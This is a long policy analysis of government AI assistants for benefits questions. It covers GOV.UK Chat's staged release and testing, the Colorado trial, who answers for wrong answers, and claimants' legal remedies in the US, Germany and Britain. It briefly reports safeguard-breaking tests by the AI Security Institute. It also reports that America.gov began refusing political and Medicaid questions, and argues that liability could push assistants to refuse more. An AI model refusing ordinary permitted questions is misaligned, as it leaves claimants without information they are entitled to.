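If Colorado had evaluated the tool in the usual way, by surveying staff and comparing new drafts with old files, it would have credited the tool with improvements that had other causes. Staff were happy and the tool's drafts looked better than the old ones, so the state might well have bought it. But adjudicators without the tool also wrote better questions than those in the old files, by a similar margin. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the eight adjudicators may have done better because they were more skilled than average, had no backlog and a clearer screen, or took more care because they were in a trial.

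The tool may still be useful despite this result. Eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a tool that drafts about as well as an experienced adjudicator with time to think could help in a crisis, when agencies hire many beginners. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but caught up when they used it. This is promising, but the finding is based on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, so it needs to be tested in a new trial with inexperienced staff.

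The adjudicators also used the tool more critically than the Los Angeles caseworkers used their chatbot. They sent its draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved it. They may have had an easier job, since a wrong rule is often harder to spot than a weak question. The editing helps explain why they saved no time.

The trial measured the quality of questions but not of decisions. An agency that copies the design should add outcomes the trial did not cover, namely how many rounds of questions a claim needs, how long the decision takes and how often people appeal. A test of a citizen-facing assistant can use the helpline as the control group. The published comparison for GOV.UK Chat is narrower. The Government Digital Service found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the website and about as good as the search function, but did not report whether people were more likely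 to end up with the right answer.

### Staged release in Britain

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 set out "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for problems that AI might solve, test possible solutions on a small scale, and expand the ones that work. Under the plan, pilots should include "robust evaluation and publishing results" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*). GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) adds that teams should quickly stop projects that perform badly. In its response to the plan, the government also agreed to look into procurement in which pilots get money quickly and controls increase with the size of the investment.

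GOV.UK Chat is older than the plan, but its release followed the same pattern.

| Stage | Who had access | What GDS checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial | 1,000 invited users | Usefulness and accuracy, which was too low for release |
| Web pilot | 10,136 users | Timed tasks, diaries, surveys and 1,084 graded answers |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 users, under a cap of 2,000, for four weeks | 1,338 answers, speed, data protection and security |
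| Soft launch, 26 March 2026 | All app users, without publicity | Behaviour in real use, safeguards and weak areas |
| Launch, 14 May 2026 | All app users, with publicity | Continued monitoring of accuracy and safety |

By launch week the app had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the assistant (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). That is far more people than in any pilot. The soft launch was a useful step between the pilots and wide use because GDS could watch the first users before a publicity campaign brought in many more. Hargrove describes the aim as checking the safeguards in real conditions and learning where the assistant worked best. This was more cautious than the American rollout of phone agents that senators criticised as hasty.

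GDS paid particular attention to security. It had the AI Security Institute, a government body, try to break the assistant's safeguards. During the pilot, the safeguards blocked all 508 attempts by users to trick the assistant into harmful or inappropriate answers. But these tests concern misuse, so they don't show how the assistant responds when a parent asks an honest question about childcare.

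Dan Neidle got his false answer about the childcare income limit after all these stages, in the month of the launch. One wrong answer doesn't prove that the testing was poor, since GDS had to expect some at a 90% accuracy rate. But a question set based on known error areas should cover such a well-known threshold. Tax and benefits specialists might also have found the error if they had spent a few days trying to get wrong answers.

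GDS also doesn't seem to have published the score that the assistant had to reach at each stage. Without that score, outsiders cannot tell whether a result met a standard set in advance or whether the team decided afterwards that it was good enough. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that user testing and "independent evaluation" measure the assistant's effectiveness, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The evaluators' report would help to settle this, but it does not appear to be public.

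Few benefits tools have reached wide use. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concludes that departments can pilot AI successfully but then meet barriers that no single project can remove. It also found that departments were often doing similar work in parallel. A shared set of graded benefits questions would save some of that effort and let agencies compare their tools.

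### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version the agency tested. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* tells teams to retest whenever the model, the data or the software around them changes, and to track versions so that they can reproduce a fault. The Government Digital Service's record of the app pilot makes this possible by naming the exact version of Anthropic's model used.

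Small changes in accuracy between versions of an assistant are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%, an agency would need about 3,800 graded answers from each version if it asked them different questions. It would need far fewer if it asked both versions the same questions, because only the questions on which their marks differ affect the comparison. If the marks differed on 6% of the questions, about 1,200 questions would be enough.

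Changes to guidance are easy to overlook, because an edited page reaches the assistant without any change to the software. GDS could link each test question to the pages its answer depends on, and rerun the linked questions whenever one of those pages is edited.

When the law changes, agencies have to update the test's expected answers before running it again. Otherwise an automated grader will mark answers that use the old rate as correct and those that use the new rate as wrong. Agencies usually know about a new rate or threshold weeks ahead, so they can prepare the answers and run the test on the day the rule takes effect.

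### Where should the pass mark lie?

One option is to compare the assistant with human staff. If a helpline answers only about half of benefits questions accurately, as in the Canadian audit, holding back an assistant that gets 90% right could leave claimants worse off. Officials also make wrong decisions. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation scheme were wrong, and that 44% of food assistance denials were incorrect, though the second figure also counts procedural mistakes.

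But even a bad assistant may do better than a neglected helpline, so an agency could use its own failure to justify a bad tool. Staff errors also tend to be scattered, while an assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. And the comparison is fair only if the agency tests both at the same time with the same questions, as the control group in Colorado shows.

GDS instead grades answers against published guidance. This is easier to apply, because graders need only the guidance and the answer. It also tests for the correct rule, which claimants are entitled to expect, rather than for an improvement on a tired official's guess. But it defines a good answer without setting how many answers must be good. Guidance can also be unclear or out of date, and an assistant that repeats it would still pass.

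A pass mark based on harm sets a stricter limit on errors that do more damage. The agency might tolerate one missing phone number in 20 answers but only one false income limit in 1,000. This suits claimants best, since they care about how much an error harms them. The agency would have to make contestable judgements about how serious each kind of error is, and grade thousands of answers to prove that serious errors are rare. That seems reasonable to expect of a national agency that answers millions of questions a year.

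The three standards work best together. The agency should judge each answer against published guidance that experts have checked against the law. It should use a limit on serious errors to decide which subjects the assistant may answer questions on, and then a comparison with staff to judge whether releasing it would leave claimants better off. If an assistant met the standards for pension rates and payment dates but not for income limits, the agency could release it for the first two subjects and send questions about income limits to a person until the assistant met the standards for those too.

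## Which public body answers for an error, and to whom?

An agency that sets a pass mark below 100% accepts that the assistant will give some wrong answers, so it should be clear beforehand who will be accountable for them. The obvious candidate is the body that runs the assistant, because it chose to release the tool and can correct or withdraw it. But a central digital service may run an assistant that explains another department's rules using a private company's model, and a claimant who gets a wrong answer may not know where to complain.

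### Six contributors to one answer

Several teams and organisations contributed to GOV.UK Chat's false statement that Tax-Free Childcare has no upper income limit. HMRC runs the scheme. Content designers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) write the most-used guides on GOV.UK, and the department concerned checks their facts. Another GDS team built the assistant, chose which pages it searches and wrote its instructions. According to GDS, the latest version uses Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI. A welfare adviser who read the answer out to a client would also have been a contributor.

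Each of them has a defence, and these defences could all be true, but the parent would still have lost the subsidy. HMRC and the writers can point to a page that states the limit correctly. The developers told the model to use only the passages it was given. Anthropic did not choose the passages, Amazon only ran the software, and the adviser trusted an official tool.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it, even if the outcome is plainly bad. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Generative assistants make the problem worse because nobody wrote or approved the sentence that caused the harm.

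Finding the cause of an error takes technical work, but the duty to answer for the error doesn't have to wait for that work. If the page omits the income limit, the fault lies with its writers and fact-checkers. If the page is right but the search did not find it, the fault lies with GDS's software. If the model had the right passage and contradicted it, the model failed, and so did GDS's instructions and final filter. An investigator needs a record of the retrieved passages to tell these cases apart. A parliamentary committee can question GDS on the day the error comes to light, and GDS can then investigate what happened.

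### What a supplier can and cannot take over

An agency's duty to the public comes from the law, and the agency can't transfer that duty by contract when it buys a model and the computers to run it from a company. No minister answers to parliament for suppliers such as Anthropic or Google, and a claimant, who is not a party to the contract, usually can't enforce it.

The Finnish Government's 2026 bill on automated advice, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta*, explains that Finland's digital services act gives authorities no basis for handing the public task of advising people to a private body. Under section 124 of the constitution, they would need a basis in other legislation to do so. The bill adds that an authority can count as the "provider" of a system under the EU's AI Act, for example if it has the system built for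 its own use or puts it into service under its own name.

The supplier should still answer to the agency for what it controls, but companies disagree about what that includes. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buying and shared services for the US government, proposed a contract clause for AI. The clause drew more than 75 comments, which Will (2026) describes in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which sells software platforms that can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of such a model's behavior. Nvidia objected that the duties would fall on publishers of open models, who may never receive government data.

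Both companies have a point about control, since neither a platform nor the publisher of a freely downloadable model can see everything that happens in an agency's system. But if the agency accepted both arguments, it would be using a tool that no supplier took responsibility for. That would be reasonable only if the agency had tested the tool itself and was ready to answer for the results. At a minimum, a contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing a model, keep old versions available for investigations, report known faults and help trace serious errors.

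Companies may also have to answer directly to the public for their own products. According to That Privacy Guy's personal blog post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world*, a Munich court ruled in June 2026 that Google is directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries it places in search results. Holding Anthropic liable to a British parent for an answer that GDS designed and published would be a large step beyond that ruling, because Google publishes its summaries itself.

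### Three ways to run an assistant

| | SSA's own tools | GOV.UK Chat | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | SSA | GDS | GSA, with the White House budget office and the National Design Studio |
| Who is responsible for the benefit rules | SSA | Departments such as DWP and HMRC | Agencies such as SSA |
| Who can change an answer | SSA | GDS through the software, GDS and departments through the web pages | The operators through the software, agencies through their websites |
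| Named suppliers | None in SSA's public statements about the policy tool | Anthropic and Amazon | Google, with Grok as a second model |
| Supplier's duties after an error | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

SSA has the shortest chain of accountability. It writes the detailed policy, runs the tools and employs the staff who use them, and by law its commissioner is responsible for everything the agency does. Someone who gets a wrong answer from its phone agent has only one place to complain. SSA's internal governance of AI seems less settled. It published an AI strategy in September 2025, but FedScoop reported that in August 2026, more than a year after the phone agent started, the agency asked the public for ways to balance speed of deployment with accountability and public trust.

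Ministers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes GDS, answer to Parliament for GOV.UK Chat, while other ministers answer for tax and benefits. GDS can't easily blame its supplier for the choice of model. GDS's lead product manager, Sam Dub, wrote in reply to a reader that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, had chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable time, and regularly reviewed the choice.

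The division between GDS and the departments is the weak point, because HMRC can't change the assistant's instructions and GDS can't look at a parent's childcare account. GDS plans eventually to transfer users to departmental support staff within the same chat, but for now users have to find the right office themselves. It would be fairer for GDS to accept every complaint about an answer and pass it to the right department, so claimants don't need to work out whether the page or the software was at fault.

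America.gov has the most complicated arrangement. The executive order that created it puts GSA, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Design Studio in charge of running the site, according to Infobae's *Trump firmó la orden que obliga a todas las agencias a integrarse* (2026). Joe Gebbia, who heads the studio, led the project. Federal agencies keep their statutory responsibilities, and the AI must be "accurate, reliable, and transparent", according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). That standard is hard to enforce without a target or a named body to check compliance. OMB's implementation memo, due by late December 2026, could supply both.

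Outsiders may find it harder to learn about a choice made in the studio than about the same choice made at GSA. *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025), a White House order issued that August, created the studio, and its administrator reports to the White House chief of staff, according to Government Executive (2026). GSA has an inspector general and is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, whereas the White House has no inspector general and the Act does not cover the president's immediate staff.

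Little is public about the suppliers beyond their names. Infobae, citing Newsweek, reports that the site does not show which model wrote an answer. FedScoop could not determine how the government procured the models, and the White House did not immediately answer its questions about the contracts.

America.gov's answers to some political questions changed soon after it opened. At first its answers on the 2020 election contradicted President Trump, but while he was still speaking at the launch it began replying that it could not answer political questions, according to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The next day some Axios staff got refusals and others got answers, and Lotz was again getting answers like the early ones by the time she published *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026). When asked how many people would lose Medicaid (health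 coverage for people on low incomes) and other support, the site gave a figure one day and refused the next, according to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*. Nobody has established the cause, despite that headline, and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted any settings. Officials may have changed the instructions, but experts told Lotz that chance, differences between the two models or stored answers could also explain the changes. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated, GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about its guardrails, and there seems to be no public log of changes.

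A benefits answer could change in the same unexplained way. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that, according to its privacy page, the site saves no conversations. This protects a claimant's privacy, but she would struggle to prove what the site had told her unless she kept a copy. Since 2023, Finnish law has required authorities to let people save their exchanges with automated advisers. Agencies could also keep a dated log of changes to an assistant's instructions, with the name of whoever approved each one, without storing anyone's questions.

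### Who can demand an account from outside?

Parliaments can question those in charge in public, but how much they learn depends on who is asking. In October 2026 the ranking (senior minority-party) members of two US House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, including document retention, supplier contracts and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). A committee looking into a benefits assistant would need much the same information. But the minority party normally can't issue a subpoena, so the administration can ignore such a request, just as it can ignore the senators' letters about SSA's phone agent.

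Auditors can test a service without relying on the agency's own figures. Canada's Auditor General did this by telephoning the tax agency and asking its chatbot questions. Auditors can usually inspect internal records too, but they can only recommend changes and publish their findings, not order the agency to act. Pressure to act comes later, when a parliamentary committee asks the agency how it has responded.

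Inspectors general are American watchdogs who work inside an agency and report to its head and to Congress. They can see internal records and subpoena documents from contractors, which could help if a supplier refused to explain a fault. In August 2024 SSA's inspector general reported that the agency had made almost $72 billion in improper payments over eight fiscal years. The same office could check how many overpayments began with wrong information from an assistant. Like auditors, inspectors general can't force an agency to follow their advice. A president can also remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

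An ombudsman investigates complaints from individuals, so complaining to one is the most natural route for a claimant whom an assistant has misled. No ombudsman seems to have published a decision on a wrong answer from a government's generative chatbot, even in the Nordic countries, where ombudsmen have long supervised public authorities. In the closest case, Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman criticised the country's tax agency because customers had no secure electronic way to send it certain tax enquiries, according to the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Measures to improve digital services in the Tax Administration*. The agency had until 29 January 2026 to report what it had done. The decision relied on the same act that governs automated advice, so a complaint about a chatbot could plausibly lead to a similar decision. In many countries, including Britain, an ombudsman can recommend a remedy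 but cannot order it.

Data protection authorities have stronger powers over a narrower subject. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for handling the nationality of childcare benefit applicants in an unlawful and discriminatory way. That case concerned claims processing and fraud detection, but the same powers would cover an AI summary that misstated a claimant's medical history. They would probably not cover a false statement about an income limit, which contains no personal data.

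Courts can order a government to act, but only if someone brings a case. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers whose Universal Credit rose and fell because two paydays sometimes fell in the same monthly assessment period. The judges held that the minister had acted irrationally by failing to fix the rules, and the government changed them that November. The mothers could challenge the rules because they had affected real awards. Someone who never claims because she was given a wrong answer has no award to dispute, and whether she could win compensation is a harder question.

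The press has no legal power over an agency, but it is the quickest check. Neidle's childcare answer made the news the month GOV.UK Chat launched, well before an audit or an ombudsman's investigation could have finished. But reporters depend on someone noticing a mistake, so they will miss most omissions.

### When should an official answer for relying on the tool?

Finland has considered this question carefully because its constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. According to the Finnish Ministry of Justice (2026), the country's public chatbots have until now given only prepared answers that the authority has checked. The 2023 rules preserved this practice by requiring authorities to verify the content of automated advice in advance and to name a person responsible for monitoring its quality. The rules excluded many kinds of AI, partly because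 lawmakers could not settle which official would be liable for what a model wrote.

The new bill would allow generative tools from January 2027 or soon after. An authority would have to verify that a tool's advice was lawful before introducing it, and supervise the tool during use. The official would then be closer to approving a system than approving each answer. That makes sense, since nobody can read an answer before the model has written it, but it makes it harder to say what the official did wrong when one answer in a thousand is false.

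Naming a responsible person still has value. In comments on draft automation rules in 2022, the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman discussed tracing responsibility to individuals and called the rules a marked improvement on the existing law. The named person should be senior enough to delay a release, pay for more testing or switch the tool off. Naming a junior quality officer with none of these powers only decides in advance who will take the blame, and creates what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

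The Finnish rules don't cover tools that only staff use, so they don't settle whether a caseworker who passes on a wrong answer is responsible for it. A useful test from accident investigation is whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers usually got a question wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion. If most trained people would make the same mistake, punishing one of them won't prevent others from making it, and the agency should answer for the tool and workload that made it likely.

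An official should answer personally for an error she could realistically have avoided, for example if she put a claimant's medical file into a chatbot that the agency had banned, repeated an answer after a warning that it was wrong, or signed a summary unread when she had time to check it. A caseworker who has no time to open the source should not answer personally, whatever her written instructions say. Officials should answer to the agency that employs them, and the agency should answer to the claimant, who should not have to prove which official was careless before getting the mistake corrected.

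### Who should answer for which error?

The division below is a proposal. It draws on the Finnish rules, the dispute over GSA's contract clause and the research on caseworkers, but no government has adopted it.

| Error | Who answers to the public | Who answers to that body |
|---|---|---|
| The official page is wrong or out of date | The department responsible for the rule | The page's writers and fact-checkers |
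| The assistant finds the wrong page, drops a condition or invents a rule | The body that runs the assistant | The senior official who approved its release |
| The supplier changes the model without notice and answers get worse | The body that runs the assistant | The supplier, under its contract |
| The cloud host leaks users' questions | The body that runs the assistant | The host, under its contract |
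| Someone changes the instructions and correct answers disappear | The body that runs the assistant | Whoever approved the change |
| A caseworker without time to check passes on a wrong answer | The caseworker's agency | The managers who set the workload |
| A caseworker ignores a specific warning or uses a banned tool | The caseworker's agency | The caseworker |
| A summary omits evidence and the claimant gets the wrong award | The agency that decides the claim | The official who signed the summary, or her managers if she had no time to read the file |

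## What can a claimant recover after acting on a wrong answer?

A public body may owe a claimant nothing even if it accepts responsibility for a wrong answer. What the claimant can recover depends on the country, the kind of loss and, often, whether the answer came from a person or a machine.

Legal systems are easiest to compare on one set of facts. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) regulation *Deemed filing date in a case of misinformation* (20 CFR 404.633) contains a suitable example. A widow contacts a Social Security office at 60 to ask about widow's benefits. An SSA employee tells her that she must be 62, so she doesn't apply. At 62 she asks again and learns that she could have claimed two years earlier. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

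### What two years of waiting cost

A widow who claims survivors benefits early gets a lower monthly rate. For people born in 1962 or later, a benefit worth $1,000 a month at full retirement age pays $715 if claimed at age 60, or $796 at age 62, according to the Social Security Administration's *Receiving Survivors Benefits Early*.

Suppose the widow's full benefit is $1,000 a month. By waiting until 62, she misses 24 payments of $715, a total of $17,160, but then gets $81 a month more than if she had not waited. Ignoring inflation and interest, the higher payments make up for the missed ones after about 212 months, when she is nearly 80.

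| Total received by age | Claim starts at 60 | Claim starts at 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $85,800 | $76,416 |
| 80 | $171,600 | $171,936 |
| 90 | $257,400 | $267,456 |

So the wrong answer costs her $9,384 if she dies at 70 and leaves her about $10,000 better off if she lives to 90. Many widows switch to their own retirement benefit if it is larger. If she did so at 70, she would collect the higher widow's rate for only eight years and would never make up the loss. Higher payments later in life also can't cover her expenses at 60.

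A late application does not normally recover the two years of missed benefits. Some claimants, such as those applying for disability benefits, can get up to 12 months of back payments, according to the Social Security Administration's *What happens if I file after the first month*. But the agency's *SSR 83-45a* explains that an application for an age-reduced widow's benefit generally cannot cover months before the one in which it is filed. The widow's first enquiry doesn't give her an earlier filing date either, because under the agency's *Applications* (2026), staff record a protected filing date for people who intend to claim, but not for those who only want information. She therefore needs a special remedy for the wrong answer.

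### Why American courts rarely hold the government to its word

Estoppel is a legal doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement if another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer as a result. For example, a landlord who tells a tenant that she can pay late may be unable to evict her for doing so. The doctrine almost never works against the US government.

The closest case to the widow's is *Schweiker v. Hansen*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981) reproduces. In June 1974 a mother spent about 15 minutes with an SSA field representative, Don Connelly, who wrongly told her that she did not qualify for mother's insurance benefits. He also ignored the agency's internal manual, which required him to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure. She learned in May 1975 that she did qualify, applied, and received the 12 months of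 back payments that the law then allowed. She also sought payments for the 12 months before the interview.

A lower court had agreed with her because she met all the substantive conditions and had missed only a procedural step. The Supreme Court reversed. Congress had made an application a condition of the benefit, and judges could not waive that condition or any other. The manual had no legal force, so Connelly's breach of it did not matter. The Court also thought that his mistake had not led her to do anything she couldn't correct, since she could have applied at any time. In practice, though, people rarely apply for a benefit after an official has told them they can't have it.

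Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former navy welder, had retired on a disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. Before taking overtime in 1986, he asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist there explained a rule that Congress had repealed in 1982 and gave him an outdated official form. Richmond earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

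The Court held that estoppel can never give a claimant money from the Treasury that a statute denies. The Constitution allows payments only under "Appropriations made by Law", and Congress had appropriated money only for people who met the conditions. The Court reasoned that if officials' mistakes could bind the Treasury, an administration could defeat a new restriction it disliked by telling everyone that the restriction did not apply. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but considered the constitutional argument irrelevant, since Congress had already appropriated money for the pension scheme and the dispute was about how to run it.

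Suing for damages does not avoid this problem, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees, excludes misrepresentation. Recovery is no easier when the wrong advice comes from a contractor. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health provider had relied on advice from Travelers, a private company acting as the government's agent, and the Supreme Court still allowed the government to recover the resulting overpayments.

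The majority in *Richmond* also argued that if agencies had to pay for bad advice, they would give less advice, and people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. This applies to chatbots too, since an agency that feared lawsuits could make its assistant refuse more questions. But the argument depends on more advice being better even when nobody is liable for mistakes. That is harder to accept when software can repeat a wrong answer to thousands of people than when a clerk gives it to one person at a counter.

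### The American misinformation rule

The Court left it to Congress to help people like Hansen, and Congress had already done so in 1989. If misinformation from an SSA officer or employee causes someone not to apply, SSA treats the application as filed on the day it gave the misinformation or the day the person met all the other conditions for benefits, whichever is later. Our widow's claim would therefore date from her 60th birthday if it also met the conditions below.

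The Social Security Administration's staff manual section *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023) lets a claimant who proves misinformation choose a later starting month if she qualifies in that month. The widow could take $17,160 in back payments and $715 a month, or give up the back payments and receive $796 a month. Her choice should depend on her health and her own retirement benefit.

She has to show four things:

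- An SSA employee, acting in an official capacity, gave her the information.
- The employee was answering her specific request about eligibility.
- The information was wrong, misleading or incomplete, given the facts that the employee knew or should have known.
- She did not apply because of it.

Incomplete information counts only if the employee's duties required them to say more. In another of the regulation's examples, an employee tells a disabled 22-year-old woman that she has too few work credits, overlooking the special rule for young workers. In a similar Supplemental Security Income (SSI) case in the manual, an employee tells a caller that his own income is too high but doesn't mention that his disabled daughter might qualify. Chatbots make this kind of omission too.

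SSA prefers written evidence, such as a letter to the claimant or its own record of her call. If there is none, a manager interviews her and looks for other evidence, for example from a neighbour who came with her to the office. Her word alone is never enough. According to the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994), SSA gives her the benefit of the doubt if her account is credible, other evidence supports it and nothing contradicts it. She can appeal against a refusal. When SSA wrote the regulation, it expected about 1,000 people a year to fill in the form for these claims.

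These claims are still hard to win. In *Henry v. Social Security Administration*, a federal appeals court rejected one because the claimant had not properly supported it. In Alaska, a couple in their seventies and nineties estimated that bad retirement advice had cost them between $120,000 and $140,000. Their interviews had taken place in 1993 and 2006, and an administrative judge found no misinformation. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska sent the case back in its *Order Allowing Plaintiffs to Apply to Withdraw Applications* because the agency had applied a new time limit to old claims. This let the court avoid the misinformation question, which it called "intensely factual and unnecessarily time-consuming".

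### Does a chatbot's answer count in the United States?

No court or appeals body seems to have published a ruling on whether an answer from SSA's phone agent, or any other chatbot, counts as misinformation under this rule, and the rule's wording fits such answers poorly.

The statute refers to an "officer or employee", and software is neither. The definition of misinformation also depends on what the employee knew or should have known, which makes little sense for a program. The regulation excludes general information such as pamphlets, and the manual extends the exclusion to general information on SSA's website, because such material covers the basics and leaves out exceptions. Information from other agencies doesn't count either, so an answer from America.gov, which other federal bodies run, would probably not qualify for that reason alone.

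A lawyer for the widow would have some good replies. If she told the phone agent that she was 60 and widowed and asked whether she could claim, its answer responded to a specific request, unlike a pamphlet. SSA also accepts its own letters as the best evidence of misinformation, and computers produce many of those letters. The most useful reply is that the manual counts State Department staff abroad as SSA employees because they "stand in the place of" SSA employees, and an automated agent that answers SSA's national number does the same.

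I doubt that argument would succeed easily, though, because State Department staff are people, unlike AI assistants, and American courts interpret laws narrowly when they cost the Treasury money. SSA could settle the matter for its own tools by changing the manual, but a court might hold that only Congress can change the word "employee".

If the argument fails, the widow may have no remedy when the phone agent gives her the wrong age. If an employee gets the same wrong age from SSA's staff policy tool and repeats it to her, she has a remedy because the information came from an employee. Moving a call from staff to software could therefore take away a legal protection, even if the software is more accurate.

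American law is more generous about money already paid. Under another SSA regulation, 20 CFR 404.510a, a person who accepts an overpayment because of wrong information from "an official source" within SSA counts as being without fault, and SSA then waives repayment. The rule also covers other government agencies that the person reasonably believed helped run the benefit. A chatbot fits the phrase "official source" much better than "employee". The difference in wording seems unintended, but it could matter a great deal to claimants.

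### Germany: the position that correct advice would have given

In Germany the argument starts from the agency's duty to give advice. Section 14 of the first book of the Social Code (SGB I) gives everyone a right to advice from the responsible agency about their social rights and obligations. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes the law. The advice must be correct, clear and complete, in language that an inexperienced person can understand. In some cases the agency must volunteer it, for instance when a claim is already under way and there is an option that any sensible person would obviously take.

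In Germany, a claimant who acts on wrong advice can claim to be put in the position that correct advice would have given her. The social courts developed this remedy, called the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*. For example, widow's pensions have different age rules, and a pension office might wrongly tell a widow to wait two years. She must show that the agency broke its duty, that she made a bad choice as a result, such as applying late, and that she lost benefits. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and she loses the claim only if she helped to cause the loss deliberately or through gross negligence.

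The agency would then treat her application as if she had made it on time. German survivors' pensions already cover up to 12 months before the application, so she would need the remedy only for the other year. The courts generally limit such back payments to four years.

This remedy can replace a missing application, but it can't change facts such as how much a claimant earned. Richmond earned too much, so in Germany he would have to rely on state liability under section 839 of the Civil Code (BGB), which gives damages in money through the civil courts. He would need to show that someone doing public work broke an official duty deliberately or carelessly. If he was partly to blame, he would get less.

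Whether a chatbot can break the duty to advise depends on what kind of information it gives. *Die sozialrechtlichen Beratungsleistungen im Überblick* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Section 13 covers general information for the public, which gives no individual a right to anything. Section 14 covers advice on one person's case. Section 15 lies between the two and covers simple answers, such as which office is responsible, given without working through the person's situation.

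A chatbot can give general information, simple answers and advice on individual cases in one conversation. A claimant who types "From what age do widow's pensions start?" is asking for general information, or at most a simple answer. One who types "I'm 60, my husband died in March and I have no job. Can I claim now?" is asking for advice on an individual case. If the chatbot replies "No, you have to wait until 62", it is difficult to see the reply as anything other than individual advice.

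The agency might not be able to defend itself by saying that it offers the chatbot only as a source of general information. German law doesn't prescribe any form for advice, and the research service notes that leaflets alone are insufficient in most cases. If the widow has asked the agency for individual advice through a channel it provides, giving her a general text might itself be a breach. The agency would have a better defence if she had left out her age, because someone who asks for advice has to supply the relevant facts.

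The German restoration claim therefore suits chatbots better than the American rule does. It depends on whether the agency advised the widow wrongly and does not require a human speaker. State liability is harder to apply because it requires fault by a person, so she would probably have to blame whoever released the tool without enough testing or left it running after complaints. No German court seems to have published a decision on how either claim applies to chatbots, so an agency could still persuade one that typing into a chatbot is no different from reading a website.

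### Britain: promises, payments and debts

British courts sometimes make a public body keep a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in her care home for life. For the doctrine to apply in such cases, the promise must be clear and without relevant qualifications, and breaking it must be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power. But a court won't normally make a public body act outside its legal powers.

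This doctrine doesn't help our widow, because it protects people who were told they would get something, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told her she would get nothing. Her problem is that British law, like American law, generally allows benefits only for people who have claimed them.

The rules on late claims give her little help. DWP can backdate Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, by one month at most, and only for listed reasons. These include illness and a breakdown of the official computer system that stops someone from claiming online, but not wrong advice. Some older benefits, now largely closed to new claimants, allow up to three months if "an officer" of the department led the person to believe that a claim would fail. This rule, too, is written as if misinformation comes from a human being.

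Her best hope is compensation for maladministration, such as wrong advice or long delay. Under a special payments scheme, DWP can make up for benefits lost through its own mistakes. The aim is much the same as in Germany, but she has no legal right to the money. If DWP refuses, she can go to an independent examiner and then, through her MP, to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. In March 2024 the Ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to women whom DWP had not properly told about a higher state pension age. That December the government accepted that its letters had gone out late, but refused to pay.

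To seek compensation for an error by GOV.UK Chat, she would first have to find out whose maladministration it was. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs the assistant, while DWP's scheme covers DWP's mistakes. Neither body seems to have said publicly which of them would pay. She could in principle sue for negligence. In 1996 the Court of Appeal held a council liable after its food inspector told guest-house owners to carry out building work that the law did not require. But a court might treat an app that anyone can use very differently from an inspector who gives orders to particular owners in person.

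A wrong answer can also leave a claimant in debt. Suppose GOV.UK Chat tells a man that his savings don't affect Universal Credit, so he never mentions the £20,000 in his account. The limit is £16,000, so every payment he gets is an overpayment. DWP can recover the money, and could do so even if its own staff had made the mistake, because an overpayment of Universal Credit is recoverable whoever caused it. Under many older benefits, DWP could normally recover an overpayment only if the claimant had misrepresented or failed to disclose something.

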